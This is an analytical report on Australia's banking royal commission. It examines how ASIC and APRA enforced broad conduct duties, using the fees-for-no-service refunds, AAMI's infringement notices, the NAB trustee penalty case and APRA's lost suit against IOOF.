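# The Hayne Royal Commission, "Why not litigate?" and the enforcement of broad conduct duties

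## The regulators, the duties and what the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry was a public inquiry that the Australian government set up on 14 December 2017. Most Australians know the inquiry as the Hayne or banking royal commission. Its only commissioner was Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of Australia's highest court, the High Court. Hayne delivered his final report on 1 February 2019. He found that banks and other financial firms had often broken the law and profited by it, and that the two agencies that regulated those firms had dealt with serious misconduct mostly by agreement and hardly ever in court.

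### The inquiry

A royal commission is a formal inquiry appointed by the head of state on the government's advice. The document appointing it, called letters patent, sets out what it may examine. A commissioner can summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and demand documents, but cannot convict or fine anyone or compensate victims. Hayne (2019) acknowledged in *Final Report* that the most the commission could give the people who had complained was a public platform.

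In May 2014 the television programme *Four Corners* and the Fairfax newspapers exposed a sales-driven culture in the Commonwealth Bank's financial planning arm. A Senate committee examining ASIC's performance then recommended a royal commission. The government resisted for more than three years, during which bad advice at National Australia Bank and anti-money-laundering reporting failures at the Commonwealth Bank also came to light. In late 2017 members of the Nationals, the junior party in the governing coalition, threatened to join the opposition in forcing an inquiry through parliament. The Prime Minister, Malcolm Turnbull, gave way and announced a royal commission on 30 November.

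The letters patent, reproduced in the appendices to the Financial Services Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019), defined misconduct widely. The definition included criminal offences, misleading conduct, breaches of duty, and breaches of any professional standard or "recognised and widely adopted benchmark for conduct". A separate paragraph covered how effective the regulators were at identifying and dealing with misconduct, which Hayne addressed in his findings about them.

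Members of the public sent 10,323 submissions about past conduct, 61 per cent of them about banking. Of the people who wrote, 7,552 had already complained about their treatment, and 87 per cent of those were unhappy with the outcome. Between March and November 2018 the commission sat for 68 days in seven rounds of hearings and called more than 130 witnesses. Hayne could not examine every complaint in public, so he chose case studies that he thought reasonably illustrative. He declined to ask for more time because he thought more examples would not usefully change his conclusions. The findings therefore rest on selected cases, read alongside the submissions and the regulators' own records, rather than a random sample of firms.

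The Financial Services Royal Commission's *Interim Report* (2018), which the government tabled in parliament on 28 September 2018, covered the first four rounds of hearings and mostly posed questions. Its first volume alone had nearly 600 question marks, according to PwC's summary, *Royal Commission Interim Report* (2018). Hayne's final report followed in February 2019 with 76 recommendations, 14 of them about the regulators.

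### ASIC and APRA

Australia splits financial regulation between two agencies, an arrangement known as "twin peaks" that goes back to the Wallis Inquiry, a review of the financial system in 1996 and 1997. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the superannuation funds that hold Australians' compulsory retirement savings. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. APRA is responsible for dealing with a bank that takes risks that might leave it unable to repay depositors, while ASIC is responsible if the bank charges customers for advice they never receive.

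The two agencies understood their jobs differently. APRA told Hayne that its core role was "proactive ex ante supervision", which means getting a firm to correct itself before harm occurs rather than enforcing the law afterwards. ASIC could less easily describe its role that way, because its governing statute directs it to "take whatever action it can take, and is necessary" to enforce the laws it administers. By 2018 it administered 11 statutes, including the Corporations Act, which had grown by 178 per cent since 1981. Hayne considered moving some of this work to the general competition and consumer regulator but decided against it. He thought the disruption would outweigh the benefits and that the fault lay in ASIC's enforcement culture, not the size of its remit.

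### The fairness duty

With some exceptions, a firm that provides financial services in Australia must hold a licence from ASIC. Section 912A of the Corporations Act, titled "General obligations", sets out the duties of every licensee. Section 912A(1)(a), as quoted by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, requires a licensee to "do all things necessary to ensure" that "the financial services covered by the ...". This report calls that requirement the fairness duty. It is a broad standard because it sets a result and leaves the firm and, in a dispute, the judge to work out what conduct achieves it. A detailed rule would instead specify the conduct, such as filing a return by a set date.

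Other paragraphs of the section require the licensee to comply with the financial services laws, stay competent and train its representatives. The consumer credit statute imposes the fairness duty on lenders in almost the same words.

Hayne reduced the conduct the law expects of financial firms to six norms: obey the law, do not mislead or deceive, act fairly, provide services that are fit for purpose, deliver them with reasonable care and skill, and, when acting for someone else, act in that person's best interests. He thought highly of the fairness duty, which, "understood properly", would embrace all six. He expected the objection that such norms are vague at the edges, but found it weak. Hard cases at the boundary of a rule do not show that the rule has no content, and most of the conduct before him was nowhere near the boundary. Until 13 March 2019, however, breaching the duty carried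 no penalty, so ASIC could act on a breach only through the firm's licence.

### The regulators' tools and the enforcement pyramid

For other breaches ASIC had a fuller set of tools. The mildest of the main five is the infringement notice, which describes an alleged breach and offers the firm a fixed penalty as an alternative to court. If the firm pays, ASIC can take no further action on that breach and, under its current enforcement policy, does not treat payment as an admission of guilt. If the firm refuses, ASIC must decide whether to sue. Infringement notices began as a quick way to collect small fines for minor offences. From 2004 Parliament widened ASIC's power to issue them, starting with breaches of the rules requiring listed companies to keep the market informed.

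An enforceable undertaking is a promise that a firm negotiates with the regulator, which usually accepts it instead of going to court. The firm might agree to compensate customers or to let someone monitor its compliance. No judge decides whether the firm broke the law, but the regulator can go to court if the firm later breaks its promise. Enforceable undertakings and paid infringement notices are both negotiated outcomes, a term for any resolution that the regulator and the firm agree on without a court ruling on the breach.

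ASIC can also suspend, cancel or vary a licence without going to court, and it can ban individuals from the industry. Licence action sits only roughly in the middle of the scale, because cancelling a large bank's licence would harm the bank and its customers more than most fines would.

Civil penalties and prosecutions both require a court. A civil penalty is a sum that a judge orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. The regulator must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, but judges expect firmer proof than in a private dispute because the purpose is to punish. ASIC can seek a civil penalty only where Parliament has attached one to the provision. By November 2018 the Corporations Act contained 72 such provisions, but the fairness duty was not one of them. In a prosecution, the prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable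 doubt. ASIC brings some minor charges itself and refers serious matters to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, a separate office that decides whether to charge. The most serious offences now carry up to 15 years in prison.

Regulators often picture such a scale as an enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator educates, warns and persuades, and most matters end there. If a firm does not respond, or if the breach is serious enough from the start, the regulator moves up towards the heaviest sanctions at the top. The lower levels depend on the upper ones, because a firm has little reason to heed a warning if it does not expect the regulator to escalate.

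Hayne accepted the enforcement pyramid. He took it to reflect the facts that some breaches matter more than others and that regulators have limited time and money. But he also read it as requiring the highest level of response when a large firm commits a serious breach, and he found that response missing.

ASIC's written policy had not ruled out going to court. The version published about four years before the commission began (ASIC, 2013) covered outcomes from negotiated resolution to prison, and stated that ASIC would generally consider criminal action for serious conduct that was dishonest, intentional or highly reckless. It also gave staff a legitimate reason to settle. One factor they were to consider was the "length and expense of a contested hearing", weighed against remedies available sooner, such as better compliance under an enforceable undertaking. A contested case against a major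 bank is nearly always long and expensive, so this factor would nearly always have favoured settlement. Hayne nonetheless judged ASIC's policies orthodox. Because they had not prevented ASIC from taking much stronger steps than it took, he concluded that rewriting them would achieve little unless ASIC also changed what it did.

### The finding

Hayne's central finding, in the executive summary of his interim report (reprinted in full by interest.co.nz), was that ASIC "rarely went to court" to seek public denunciation and punishment of misconduct, and that APRA "never went to court". When misconduct came to light, the firm usually apologised, began a slow programme of remediation (repayment or repair for the customers it had harmed) and negotiated at length with ASIC over a media release, an infringement notice or an enforceable undertaking. In the undertakings, firms conceded only that ASIC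 had reasonable "concerns" about their conduct. Some undertakings included a "community benefit payment", but it was well below the penalty ASIC could have sought in court.

Hayne wrote more cautiously that when ASIC decided how to respond to misconduct, its starting point "appears to have been: How can this be resolved by agreement?" He was inferring the agency's habits from what it did in case after case. ASIC did little to contest the finding, and in its response to the interim report it accepted that its approach to enforcement had to change. Hayne repeated the finding in the final report and noted that ASIC had by then adopted the opposite starting question, "Why not litigate?"

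Over ten years, ASIC collected less than A$1.3 million from the major banks through infringement notices. The largest bank earned about 7,000 times that amount in a single year. The ASIC figure comes from the interim report, as cited by the law firm Chapman Tripp in an article on Mondaq.

ASIC was in court quite often, so the finding that it "rarely" went to court is best read as one about serious misconduct by large firms. According to a passage of the interim report quoted in The New Daily (2018), 70 per cent of ASIC's enforcement outcomes came from one team that dealt with small businesses. That team mainly prosecuted company directors who had failed to help liquidators. These are strict liability offences, for which the prosecutor need not prove intent. Court action against large firms for serious misconduct was the exception, though ASIC did sue Westpac in 2017 over how the bank assessed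 home loans.

Hayne was less critical of APRA. He wrote that its inactivity "may, perhaps, be more readily understood" because its mandate led it to consider governance and risk culture in terms of how they affected financial stability. He still criticised it for bringing no proceedings and holding only one prudential inquiry, into the Commonwealth Bank, after repeated incidents had, as APRA admitted, already damaged the bank's reputation.

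These criticisms applied to enforcement generally, not to broad duties in particular. In the final report's discussion of litigation, Hayne was concerned with the "offence and civil penalty provisions" of the financial services laws as a whole, and he objected to treating a breach of them as a lesser kind of lawbreaking. Some of those provisions are fairly specific. One requires licensees to report significant breaches to ASIC, and PwC noted Hayne's evident frustration that nobody had ever pursued clear and material failures to report. The fairness duty carried no penalty, so it fell outside this class. The commission therefore isn't proof that broad standards go unenforced because they are broad, since ASIC was also settling cases under narrow provisions.

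In the interim report, Hayne used the fairness duty to question whether Parliament needed to pass new laws. The law already required firms to provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly, and "much more often than not" the conduct he condemned was already unlawful. Another "Do not do that" statute would complicate an already complex body of law, and he asked what anyone would gain from it. The Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, made a similar argument on the day the report was released. According to The Conversation, he said banks would be more likely to comply if the regulators enforced existing laws and imposed existing penalties.

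That works well for the provisions that carried penalties, but less well for the fairness duty, Hayne's own example, because the regulator could not seek a penalty for breaches of it. Hayne's doubt about restating duties did not extend to the sanctions behind them. In the final report, he recommended civil penalties for superannuation trustees who breach their existing covenants to members. He also wanted the key promises to customers in voluntary industry codes to have statutory force, so that breaking one would be against the law.

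## Two negotiated outcomes: fees for no service and AAI's infringement notices

Hayne's clearest example of settling by agreement was the scandal known as fees for no service. Over about a decade, financial advice firms, including those owned by the largest banks and the wealth manager AMP, charged customers for advice they never received. ASIC first received a report of the problem in 2013 but did not sue anyone over it until September 2018. Hayne's main example of a weak infringement notice was a much smaller matter, in which the insurer AAI paid A$43,200 to end a dispute over advertising it still believed was lawful.

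### How firms charged for advice they never gave

Clients who consulted a financial adviser often agreed to pay an ongoing fee. In return, the adviser usually promised little more than a yearly review of their finances. The Financial Services Royal Commission heard that advisers at one Commonwealth Bank subsidiary could earn the fee just by offering the review. Another subsidiary, Commonwealth Financial Planning, had a package with a fee of up to 0.94 per cent a year of the money under advice, or up to A$1,880 a year on A$200,000. Firms deducted the fee directly from the client's investment or superannuation account, and it appeared as one line in a periodic statement.

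Firms tracked the fees they received, but many kept no proper record of whether the adviser had done the review. Some advisers had more clients than they could see in a year, often because they had taken over the client list of an adviser who had left. AMP encouraged a trade in these lists with a standing offer to buy them at a multiple of their annual income. Clients on such a list were more profitable when the adviser did less for them. Firms continued to collect fees after the adviser had left or the client had died, and they kept the money themselves if a client had no adviser.

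Andrew Thorburn, the chief executive of National Australia Bank (NAB), told Hayne that this was "just professional negligence". APRA's chair, Wayne Byres, put much of it down to poor computer systems. Hayne accepted neither explanation, because the sums were too large and the practice had gone on for too long at too many sophisticated firms. He thought the worst cases were those where the firm's own records showed that the client had no adviser or was dead. A jury, he thought, could find a firm that charged such clients guilty of dishonest conduct under section 1041G of the Corporations Act, an offence that then carried up to ten years in prison for an individual. A prosecutor would have to prove that ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest and that the defendant knew they would.

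ASIC had apparently not considered the criminal law until a witness was asked about it at the hearings in August 2018. It then began to examine one firm, and in November Hayne sent ASIC information about at least two more.

### From the announcement to the undertakings

ANZ, one of the four major banks, made the first breach report on 15 August 2013. ASIC later told the Senate that ANZ believed, when it reported, that only a small percentage of customers had missed out. In April 2015 ASIC announced that it was investigating "multiple instances" of firms charging for advice they had not provided, and that it would consider every regulatory option, including enforcement.

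Eighteen months later, ASIC published *Financial advice* (2016), a report covering AMP, Macquarie and the four major banks. ASIC had found systemic failures at AMP, ANZ, the Commonwealth Bank and NAB. It estimated that about 200,000 customers were due more than A$178 million in compensation, of which the firms had paid or agreed to pay A$23.7 million. ASIC wrote that most of the failures dated from before July 2013, when new rules on ongoing fees became compulsory. Those rules required advisers to send clients a yearly statement of the fees they had paid and the services they had received, but Parliament phased the rules in so that no adviser had to send a first statement until July 2014.

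ASIC took no formal step against a firm for another eighteen months. Its deputy chair, Peter Kell, told Hayne that most of its work on the project had focused on remediation. Then, a few days before the commission was to take evidence on the subject, ASIC accepted two enforceable undertakings.

The first undertaking was from ANZ. According to ASIC (2018), ANZ had failed to give documented annual reviews to more than 10,000 customers who paid for its Prime Access package between 2006 and 2013. It agreed to make a community benefit payment of A$3 million and to have senior managers attest, with an audit, that it was now providing the reviews and had fixed its systems. It had already repaid A$46.81 million of an estimated A$46.85 million. A week later ASIC (2018) announced a similar undertaking from Commonwealth Financial Planning and its sister company BW Financial Advice. They either had failed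 to review the finances of about 31,500 customers or could find no evidence of having done so. They also agreed to pay A$3 million, on top of about A$88.6 million in refunds before interest.

In both cases ASIC was concerned, among other things, that the firm had breached the fairness duty. It was also concerned that ANZ's advice arm had known of confirmed missed reviews as early as 2008, and that senior managers at Commonwealth Financial Planning had known of a possible wider problem from mid-2012 but did not report it for two years. In the undertakings the firms acknowledged only that ASIC's concerns were "reasonably held", which a firm can say even about an allegation it considers wrong. Hayne thought the wording fell well short of a frank admission, and no court or regulator had publicly denounced the conduct.

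The fairness duty still carried no penalty, so ASIC could have had the banks fined only by proving that they had breached another provision. It took that approach against NAB's superannuation companies five months later.

### Did the charging continue?

Hayne wrote that despite ASIC's investigation "some entities may have continued to charge" for services they did not provide until he examined the matter in public. He based this mainly on how firms behaved once the hearings began. In April 2018 the commission heard that Count Financial, another Commonwealth Bank company, had charged dead clients for ongoing advice. Other firms then checked, apparently for the first time, whether they had done the same. NAB reported in May that it had. AMP found that it had kept charging members insurance premiums after their deaths, and by September it had identified 4,645 affected customers.

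Later disclosures support his view. ASIC (2019) reported that by the time ANZ delivered its attestation in 2019, it had found another 1,410 reviews that it had failed to provide between January 2014 and March 2018. That period begins after the one its original refunds covered and ends in the month ANZ signed the undertaking. NAB's superannuation companies kept deducting one disputed fee until September 2018, almost three and a half years after ASIC's announcement.

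It is harder to say whether an early lawsuit would have stopped the charging sooner. Hayne's argument was about the firms' attitude. They haggled with ASIC for months over how to run their repayment programmes, which he took as a sign that they did not accept they had done wrong. He thought that position would have been much harder to maintain once a court had ruled against them.

### The first lawsuit

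On 6 September 2018 ASIC sued MLC Nominees and NULIS Nominees, two NAB group companies that had been successive trustees of a large superannuation fund. It was ASIC's first court action over fees for no service. The case concerned the plan service fee, which paid for a financial adviser attached to an employer's superannuation plan.

The trustees had wrongly charged two groups of members. The first was about 220,000 people who had no adviser. The fund's terms allowed the fee to go only to an adviser, but the fund's administrator, also part of the NAB group, deducted A$33.6 million from these members and kept it. People in the second group had an adviser through their employer and then left the job. The fee continued after the fund moved them to a personal account, although the adviser no longer owed them anything. The trustees did not tell them they had the right to switch the fee off. According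 to ASIC's *NAB superannuation trustee companies to pay $57.5 million penalty* (2020), the second group numbered about 457,000 and paid A$71.9 million.

ASIC's account of the negotiations before the suit appears in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v MLC Nominees Pty Ltd* (2020). In October 2017 ASIC sent the NAB group an outline of suspected offences. NAB and the trustees replied that they had properly informed the members. In March 2018 the trustees offered refunds to members in the second group, but only on request, and still maintained that they had done nothing unlawful. ASIC insisted on full repayment, and the trustees agreed in June. They kept denying the breaches that carried a penalty until May 2019, eight months into the lawsuit. Justice Yates, who heard the case, could not see how anyone could have argued cogently for that denial.

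The refunds were negotiated and the admissions came from the lawsuit, although the royal commission's hearings were under way by June 2018 and the trustees had reason to settle quickly.

The trustees had admitted the breaches, so only the size of the penalty was in dispute. ASIC argued that the total could exceed A$140 million and the trustees suggested about A$20 million, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's note on the case, *Federal Court highlights principles determining civil penalties*. On 11 September 2020 Justice Yates ordered the trustees to pay A$57.5 million, A$49.5 million of it from MLC Nominees. This was the largest total penalty a court had ordered in a civil case brought by ASIC. He called the breaches "very serious", but nobody had shown that the trustees misled members deliberately, and the NAB group had already repaid the members. He set a penalty of A$22.5 million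 for the breaches involving members without advisers, compared with the A$60 million to A$70 million ASIC had asked for.

The whole sum was for making false or misleading statements about the fee, which the ASIC Act prohibits. Justice Yates also declared that both trustees had breached the fairness duty, in part by taking the fees and by failing to tell members that they could turn them off. He could not impose a penalty for those breaches because they predated March 2019. The trustees had admitted the breaches, so he did not have to resolve any dispute about what the duty required.

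### How much the firms repaid

Compensation for fees for no service eventually far exceeded predictions. By the end of 2022, the six institutions had paid or offered A$4.416 billion to almost 1.6 million customers, according to the last count (ASIC 2023). NAB accounted for A$1.38 billion and the Commonwealth Bank for A$1.12 billion. Earlier figures come from the royal commission and from ASIC's *Update on financial advice institutions fees for no service refund programs* (2017).

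| Date | Paid or offered | Estimated total at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | A$23.7 million | A$178 million | Financial Services Royal Commission |
| October 2017 | A$215.9 million | A$219.5 million | ASIC |
| August 2018 | A$260 million | A$850 million | Financial Services Royal Commission |
| December 2022 | A$4,416 million | Most programmes substantially complete | ASIC |

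In October 2017 the refunds looked 98 per cent complete, but they had reached only about 5 per cent of the eventual figure. Part of the growth came from refunds to customers of advisers who worked under a bank's licence but were not its employees. Westpac had still set nothing aside for these customers when its chief executive gave evidence in November 2018. Poor records also slowed the work, and some firms admitted to Hayne that they had given it too little attention. It is impossible to separate the effect of the public hearings from that of the lawsuits and ASIC's continued pressure. But when ASIC was dealing with the firms privately, it had to work with an estimate that was much too low and depended on the firms' own searches.

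### AAI's advertising

AAI, part of the Suncorp insurance group, sells home insurance under the brand AAMI. One of its policies, Complete Replacement Cover, has no fixed insured sum. AAMI advertised that it would repair or rebuild a damaged house whatever the cost. But the policy allowed it to pay the customer its own estimate of the cost instead and leave the customer to arrange the work. A member of parliament raised concerns about this after the 2015 bushfires at Wye River, Victoria.

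ASIC considered the advertisements misleading and issued four infringement notices for statements on AAMI's website and on radio between November 2016 and July 2017. AAMI changed the advertisements and agreed to explain the claims process better (ASIC, *AAMI pays $43,200 for misleading advertising*, 2017).

Gary Dransfield, a senior AAI executive, testified at the royal commission that AAI had maintained throughout ASIC's investigation that its advertising was not misleading. AAI paid because it thought it appropriate to meet the regulator's requirements. The general view in the company was that "we should pay the penalty [and] move on".

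The four notices cost AAI A$43,200, about 0.01 per cent of the A$426 million in premiums that the policies brought in that year. Hayne suggested at the hearing that a company could see this as "a very low cost of doing business", according to Insurance News' *Replacement cover penalties*.

AAI had already paid A$20,400 on two infringement notices over car insurance advertisements from 2014. The advertisements claimed that customers who switched to AAMI could save an average of A$357. ASIC's *AAMI Pays $20,400 penalty for misleading car insurance advertising* (2015) explains that the saving came from choosing the highest excess (the part of a claim the customer bears) instead of the lowest. The first payment did not keep the company out of trouble for long, but the later advertisements were for a different product, and two episodes are not much evidence.

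### Why paying was rational

A simple inequality shows what was wrong with the size of these sanctions. A firm that weighs costs against benefits will avoid misconduct only if

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that it will suffer a sanction, *S* is the size of the sanction and *G* is what it gains from the misconduct. If a firm has a one in four chance of paying A$1 million, the expected cost is A$250,000, and any gain above that makes the misconduct worthwhile.

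If AAI had known for certain that the four notices would come (*p* = 1), they would have deterred it only if the advertising was worth less than A$43,200. AAI's gain from the advertising would have been smaller than the premiums it collected, because an insurer pays most premiums out in claims and expenses, and many customers would have bought the policy anyway. But if AAI kept, say, ten cents of each extra dollar as profit, the advertising had to bring in only A$432,000 of new premiums, a tenth of one per cent of the year's total, to cover the notices.

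Once it received the notices, AAI could pay A$43,200 and bar ASIC from taking the matter further, or refuse and risk a lawsuit. Insurance News reported that a court could have imposed up to A$1.8 million for each contravention, or A$7.2 million for all four. Courts seldom impose the maximum, but even if the penalty were a tenth of that, A$720,000, paying would have cost less than the expected penalty if AAI put the chance of being sued and losing above 6 per cent. Lawyers' fees could also easily exceed A$43,200, so even a company quite sure that it had done nothing wrong might sensibly pay. The payment therefore doesn't show whether AAI broke the law.

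The calculation changes for the fees-for-no-service cases because a firm that is caught has to refund its customers, so it profits only if it escapes. A sanction on top of the refund then deters if *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, that is, if *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*). ANZ refunded about A$46.85 million and paid a further A$3 million, so its undertaking would deter only a firm that put its chance of being caught at 94 per cent or more. For the Commonwealth Bank companies the threshold is 97 per cent.

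The NAB trustees' penalty of A$57.5 million, set against A$105.5 million in fees, reduces the chance of being caught that is needed to deter misconduct to about 65 per cent. That figure would be lower still if it counted only the NAB group's own gain, because much of the money went to outside advisers. ASIC argued in that case that a penalty no larger than the wrongful gain cannot deter. Since March 2019, courts have been able to impose a penalty of up to three times the benefit for this kind of contravention. At three times the benefit, a 25 per cent chance of being caught is enough.

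These calculations leave out bad publicity and legal costs, both of which make misconduct more expensive. They also assume that someone weighed the gain against the sanction. If Thorburn was right and the banks were merely careless, *G* is better understood as the money they saved by not building systems to check that advisers had done the work. A small sanction still gives a firm little reason to spend that money.

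### Notices and matters of judgment

Hayne wanted to keep infringement notices, which he thought suited lax administration, such as filing a return late, where the firm has either met the requirement or not. He concluded that a notice will rarely if ever be appropriate where a provision requires an "evaluative judgment". His examples were the ban on misleading conduct and an insurer's duty of utmost good faith. He made this conclusion part of his Recommendation 6.2 on ASIC's enforcement. He added that, except for administrative failings, a notice would rarely be appropriate against a large corporation, whatever the provision.

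Others had made similar complaints. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, had called the use of notices for substantive breaches "lazy regulation" that did not guide the community on what conduct was prohibited. A government taskforce reviewing ASIC's powers rejected the criticism in 2017 and recommended extending notices to more provisions. When Hayne reported, a bill to do so was before the Senate. He doubted that the expansion so far had served the public well.

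AAI's case shows why Hayne drew the line where he did. Whether its advertising was misleading depended on how an ordinary listener would understand a promise to rebuild a house, and on whether AAMI should have mentioned the cash option. ASIC and AAI disagreed about that before the notices, and the payment did not settle it. Another insurer planning a similar campaign would have learned ASIC's opinion and how much ignoring it might cost, but not whether the campaign would break the law.

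The difficulty is greater for broad duties. "Efficiently, honestly and fairly" requires an evaluative judgment in nearly every case, and firms learn what such words require largely from courts applying them to particular facts. Both 2018 undertakings had the same defect as the notices, because they cited the fairness duty without settling whether the banks had breached it. The case for going to court holds even when conduct seems plainly unfair, such as charging a dead client for advice, because a regulator should win those cases most easily and the firms involved had still not conceded a breach.

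### What the negotiated tools did well

Customers got their money sooner. By October 2017, before the royal commission or any lawsuit, firms had paid or offered A$215.9 million. NULIS had paid A$116.7 million to members by May 2019, about sixteen months before the court set the penalty, which went to the state. Most of the A$4.4 billion came from repayment programmes that ASIC monitored. Hayne criticised ASIC for making compensation its only aim, but compensation was what customers most needed.

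An undertaking can also govern a firm's future conduct. Commonwealth Financial Planning had agreed to have the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its systems. The first report, described in ASIC's *Update on Commonwealth Bank Fees for No Service Court-enforceable undertaking* (2018), was fairly mild, though it noted too many manual processes. The second, in January 2019, raised further concerns, and the bank could not give the assurance that ASIC required. Under a clause in the undertaking, the company then had to stop charging ongoing fees immediately and sign up no new clients for ongoing services, while existing clients kept their services without paying (ASIC 2019). It also began moving to a model in which customers paid only after receiving the service. ASIC said it was satisfied after a final report at the end of May (ASIC 2019). All this took less than fourteen months from the signing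 of the undertaking, and a penalty alone would not have achieved these changes.

A settlement also makes the outcome certain. ASIC won its case against the NAB trustees but got less than half of what it had sought. If it had sued AAI, it might have lost outright, and the advertising would probably have ended long before a judgment.

Hayne replied that avoiding court does not guarantee a quicker result, and the dates in the fees-for-no-service cases support him. ANZ gave its undertaking more than four and a half years after its breach report, whereas the NAB case took two years from filing to penalty, although ASIC had been investigating for some time before it sued. ASIC also did not have to choose between refunds and a lawsuit, since NAB's members benefited from both.

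Hayne still accepted that an undertaking could sometimes be the better outcome, provided ASIC had first considered whether it would deter the firm and others. If ASIC suspected a breach of a civil penalty provision, he thought it should generally refuse an undertaking unless the firm admitted breaking a specific law. As worded, that policy would not have required ANZ or the Commonwealth Bank companies to admit breaching the fairness duty, which was not yet a civil penalty provision.

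## APRA, private supervision and the case against IOOF

APRA went to court even less often than ASIC. Its *Enforcement Strategy Review* (2019), an internal review with an outside advisory panel, found that APRA obtained no civil penalties, criminal penalties, injunctions or court disqualifications between July 2013 and June 2018. In December 2018 it sued the superannuation trustees and executives of the wealth manager IOOF, and it lost on every allegation.

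### The trustees' covenants

A superannuation fund is a trust, in which a trustee company controls and manages the money for the members. A bank promises to repay a fixed sum, but most superannuation trustees promise only to manage the money in a certain way. Section 52 of the Superannuation Industry (Supervision) Act includes these promises, called covenants, in each fund's rules. A trustee must use the care, skill and diligence of a prudent superannuation trustee. It must carry out its duties and use its powers in the members' best interests. If those interests conflict with its own or someone else's, it must put the members first. Section 52A places similar obligations on the trustee's directors.

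Like the fairness duty, the best interests covenant is a broad standard, and some trustees told the Financial Services Royal Commission that it was complicated to apply. NAB and its trustee NULIS argued that it only qualified how a trustee performed particular duties and was not an overarching obligation. Another trustee had told APRA that "the so-called pub test", an Australian phrase for whether ordinary people would find something acceptable, was a proxy for the covenant. Hayne thought both descriptions misleading and wrote that the concept of acting in members' best interests "is not hard to understand".

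The Act prohibited breaches of the covenants but set no civil or criminal penalty for them. Members who lost money could sue for the loss, but they needed the court's permission to sue a director and seldom knew enough about a fund's affairs to suspect a breach. Every trustee's licence required it to perform its duties properly, so APRA could treat a breach of covenant as a breach of the licence and direct the trustee to comply. APRA could seek a penalty only if the trustee disobeyed.

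ASIC could enforce the covenants only where they concerned what trustees disclosed to members. APRA was responsible for the rest, but Hayne thought it did not naturally administer them with consumer protection in mind. He concluded that when a trustee breached a covenant and harmed a member in a way that did not involve disclosure, "the prospect of regulatory action is slight".

Parliament was therefore partly to blame, as it was with the fairness duty. In Recommendation 3.7, Hayne proposed civil penalties for trustees and directors who breached their covenants. Under an existing section of the Act, a breach would then also be a crime if the person acted dishonestly for gain or meant to deceive or defraud someone. A bill already before Parliament covered the directors' covenants, and in 2019 Parliament passed a version that also covered trustees. But the missing penalty is only part of the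 explanation, because APRA could already ask a court to disqualify directors and obtained no such orders in the five years its reviewers examined.

### Why APRA preferred to act in private

APRA's chair, Wayne Byres, told Hayne that there were "obvious tensions" between supervising firms and suing them. He said that if APRA were taking a great deal of enforcement action, he "would probably have to conclude we were a poor prudential supervisor", because it should be preventing problems. APRA groups itself with safety regulators, such as those for air travel. It would be odd to judge an air safety regulator by how many airlines it prosecuted after crashes.

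Publicity also carries a risk for a prudential supervisor that most regulators do not face. If depositors learn that APRA is worried about a bank, they may withdraw their money and make the bank's position worse. APRA could also point out that Australian institutions stayed relatively stable through the global financial crisis, partly because it had made them hold plenty of capital, and that the International Monetary Fund assessed its supervision favourably in 2018.

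Other reasons had more to do with caution. After the insurer HIH failed in 2001, APRA became more willing to intervene early, but it then lost several proceedings and had some of its disqualifications of former HIH directors overturned. One employee told the reviewers that APRA seemed willing to use coercive powers only if the firm was sure to accept them or APRA was sure to win in court. APRA had never drawn on its emergency enforcement fund, set up in 2007–08. About half of its supervisors expected more enforcement to make firms less open with them, but regulators elsewhere told the reviewers that firms cooperate best with an agency that is fair and has shown it will act.

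Hayne thought private persuasion could not deter misconduct, because deterrence depends on "visible public denunciation and punishment". He also cited the Wallis Inquiry's warning that an agency responsible for both financial safety and consumer protection tends to put safety first. The fear of unsettling an institution also seems a weaker reason for supervising most superannuation trustees privately than for supervising banks that way, since most trustees have not promised a fixed sum that they might fail to pay.

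Private supervision had also missed problems it was supposed to catch. In 2017 APRA reviewed the framework that AMP's trustees used to monitor the related companies running their funds, and called it "robust". Hayne found that the trustees had nonetheless approved a related company's timetable for moving members into new default products without asking how the timing would affect them. Nobody had told the trustees that the company had considered the effect on AMP's profits. Byres conceded that APRA had concentrated on whether firms had good frameworks and policies, assuming that things would then "broadly work as intended", and said it needed to "get deeper".

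Hayne recommended giving ASIC power to enforce the covenants and expected it to bring most cases. ASIC already enforced similar duties against the managers of other investment funds, and the same conduct might breach both a covenant and the fairness duty. APRA would keep its powers for prudential purposes. The government endorsed ASIC's larger role.

### The case against IOOF

The royal commission examined IOOF's superannuation business in August 2018. APRA (2019) said it had already spent several years trying to resolve its concerns with the company. On 6 December, APRA sued two IOOF trustee companies, IIML and Questor, and five people, including the managing director, Christopher Kelaher, and the chairman, George Venardos. It asked for declarations that the trustees, Kelaher and Venardos had breached their covenants, and for orders disqualifying all five people. It could not ask for a penalty,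 because the conduct predated the 2019 amendments.

The case covered five incidents between 2007 and 2018. According to the news report *Australian regulator loses court battle against wealth manager IOOF*, APRA mainly accused the company of using members' own money to compensate them for losses it had caused. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that APRA complained of three such occasions in 2015. If a trustee pays compensation from a fund's reserves, the members collectively bear the loss. APRA said the trustees had arguable claims against other IOOF companies, including the service company that employed the group's staff and did nearly all of the trustees' work. Kelaher and three of the other executives APRA had sued were also officers of the service company, so they would have been on both sides of any claim against it.

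Justice Jagot heard the case over nine days in July 2019. On 20 September she dismissed it and ordered APRA to pay the other side's costs. In her Federal Court of Australia judgment, *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority v Kelaher* (2019), she criticised how APRA tried to prove its case as much as what it alleged.

APRA relied entirely on IOOF's own documents, some of which described the incidents as breaches. It treated those descriptions as admissions. Justice Jagot held that a company cannot effectively admit a legal conclusion, which the court must reach on all the evidence. She also found the documents unreliable as admissions. They were written with hindsight and in general terms, for readers who already knew IOOF's systems, and APRA had not proved what those systems were.

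This gap undermined the argument about compensation. To show that the trustees had neglected a worthwhile claim against the service company, APRA had to show that the claim existed. That meant proving what had gone wrong and in which system, that someone should have foreseen it, and what reasonable precaution would have prevented it. APRA proved that something had gone wrong and that members had lost money, and asked the judge to infer the rest. She wrote that the facts "by no means speak for themselves" and that APRA had in effect treated the trustees as insurers of their members.

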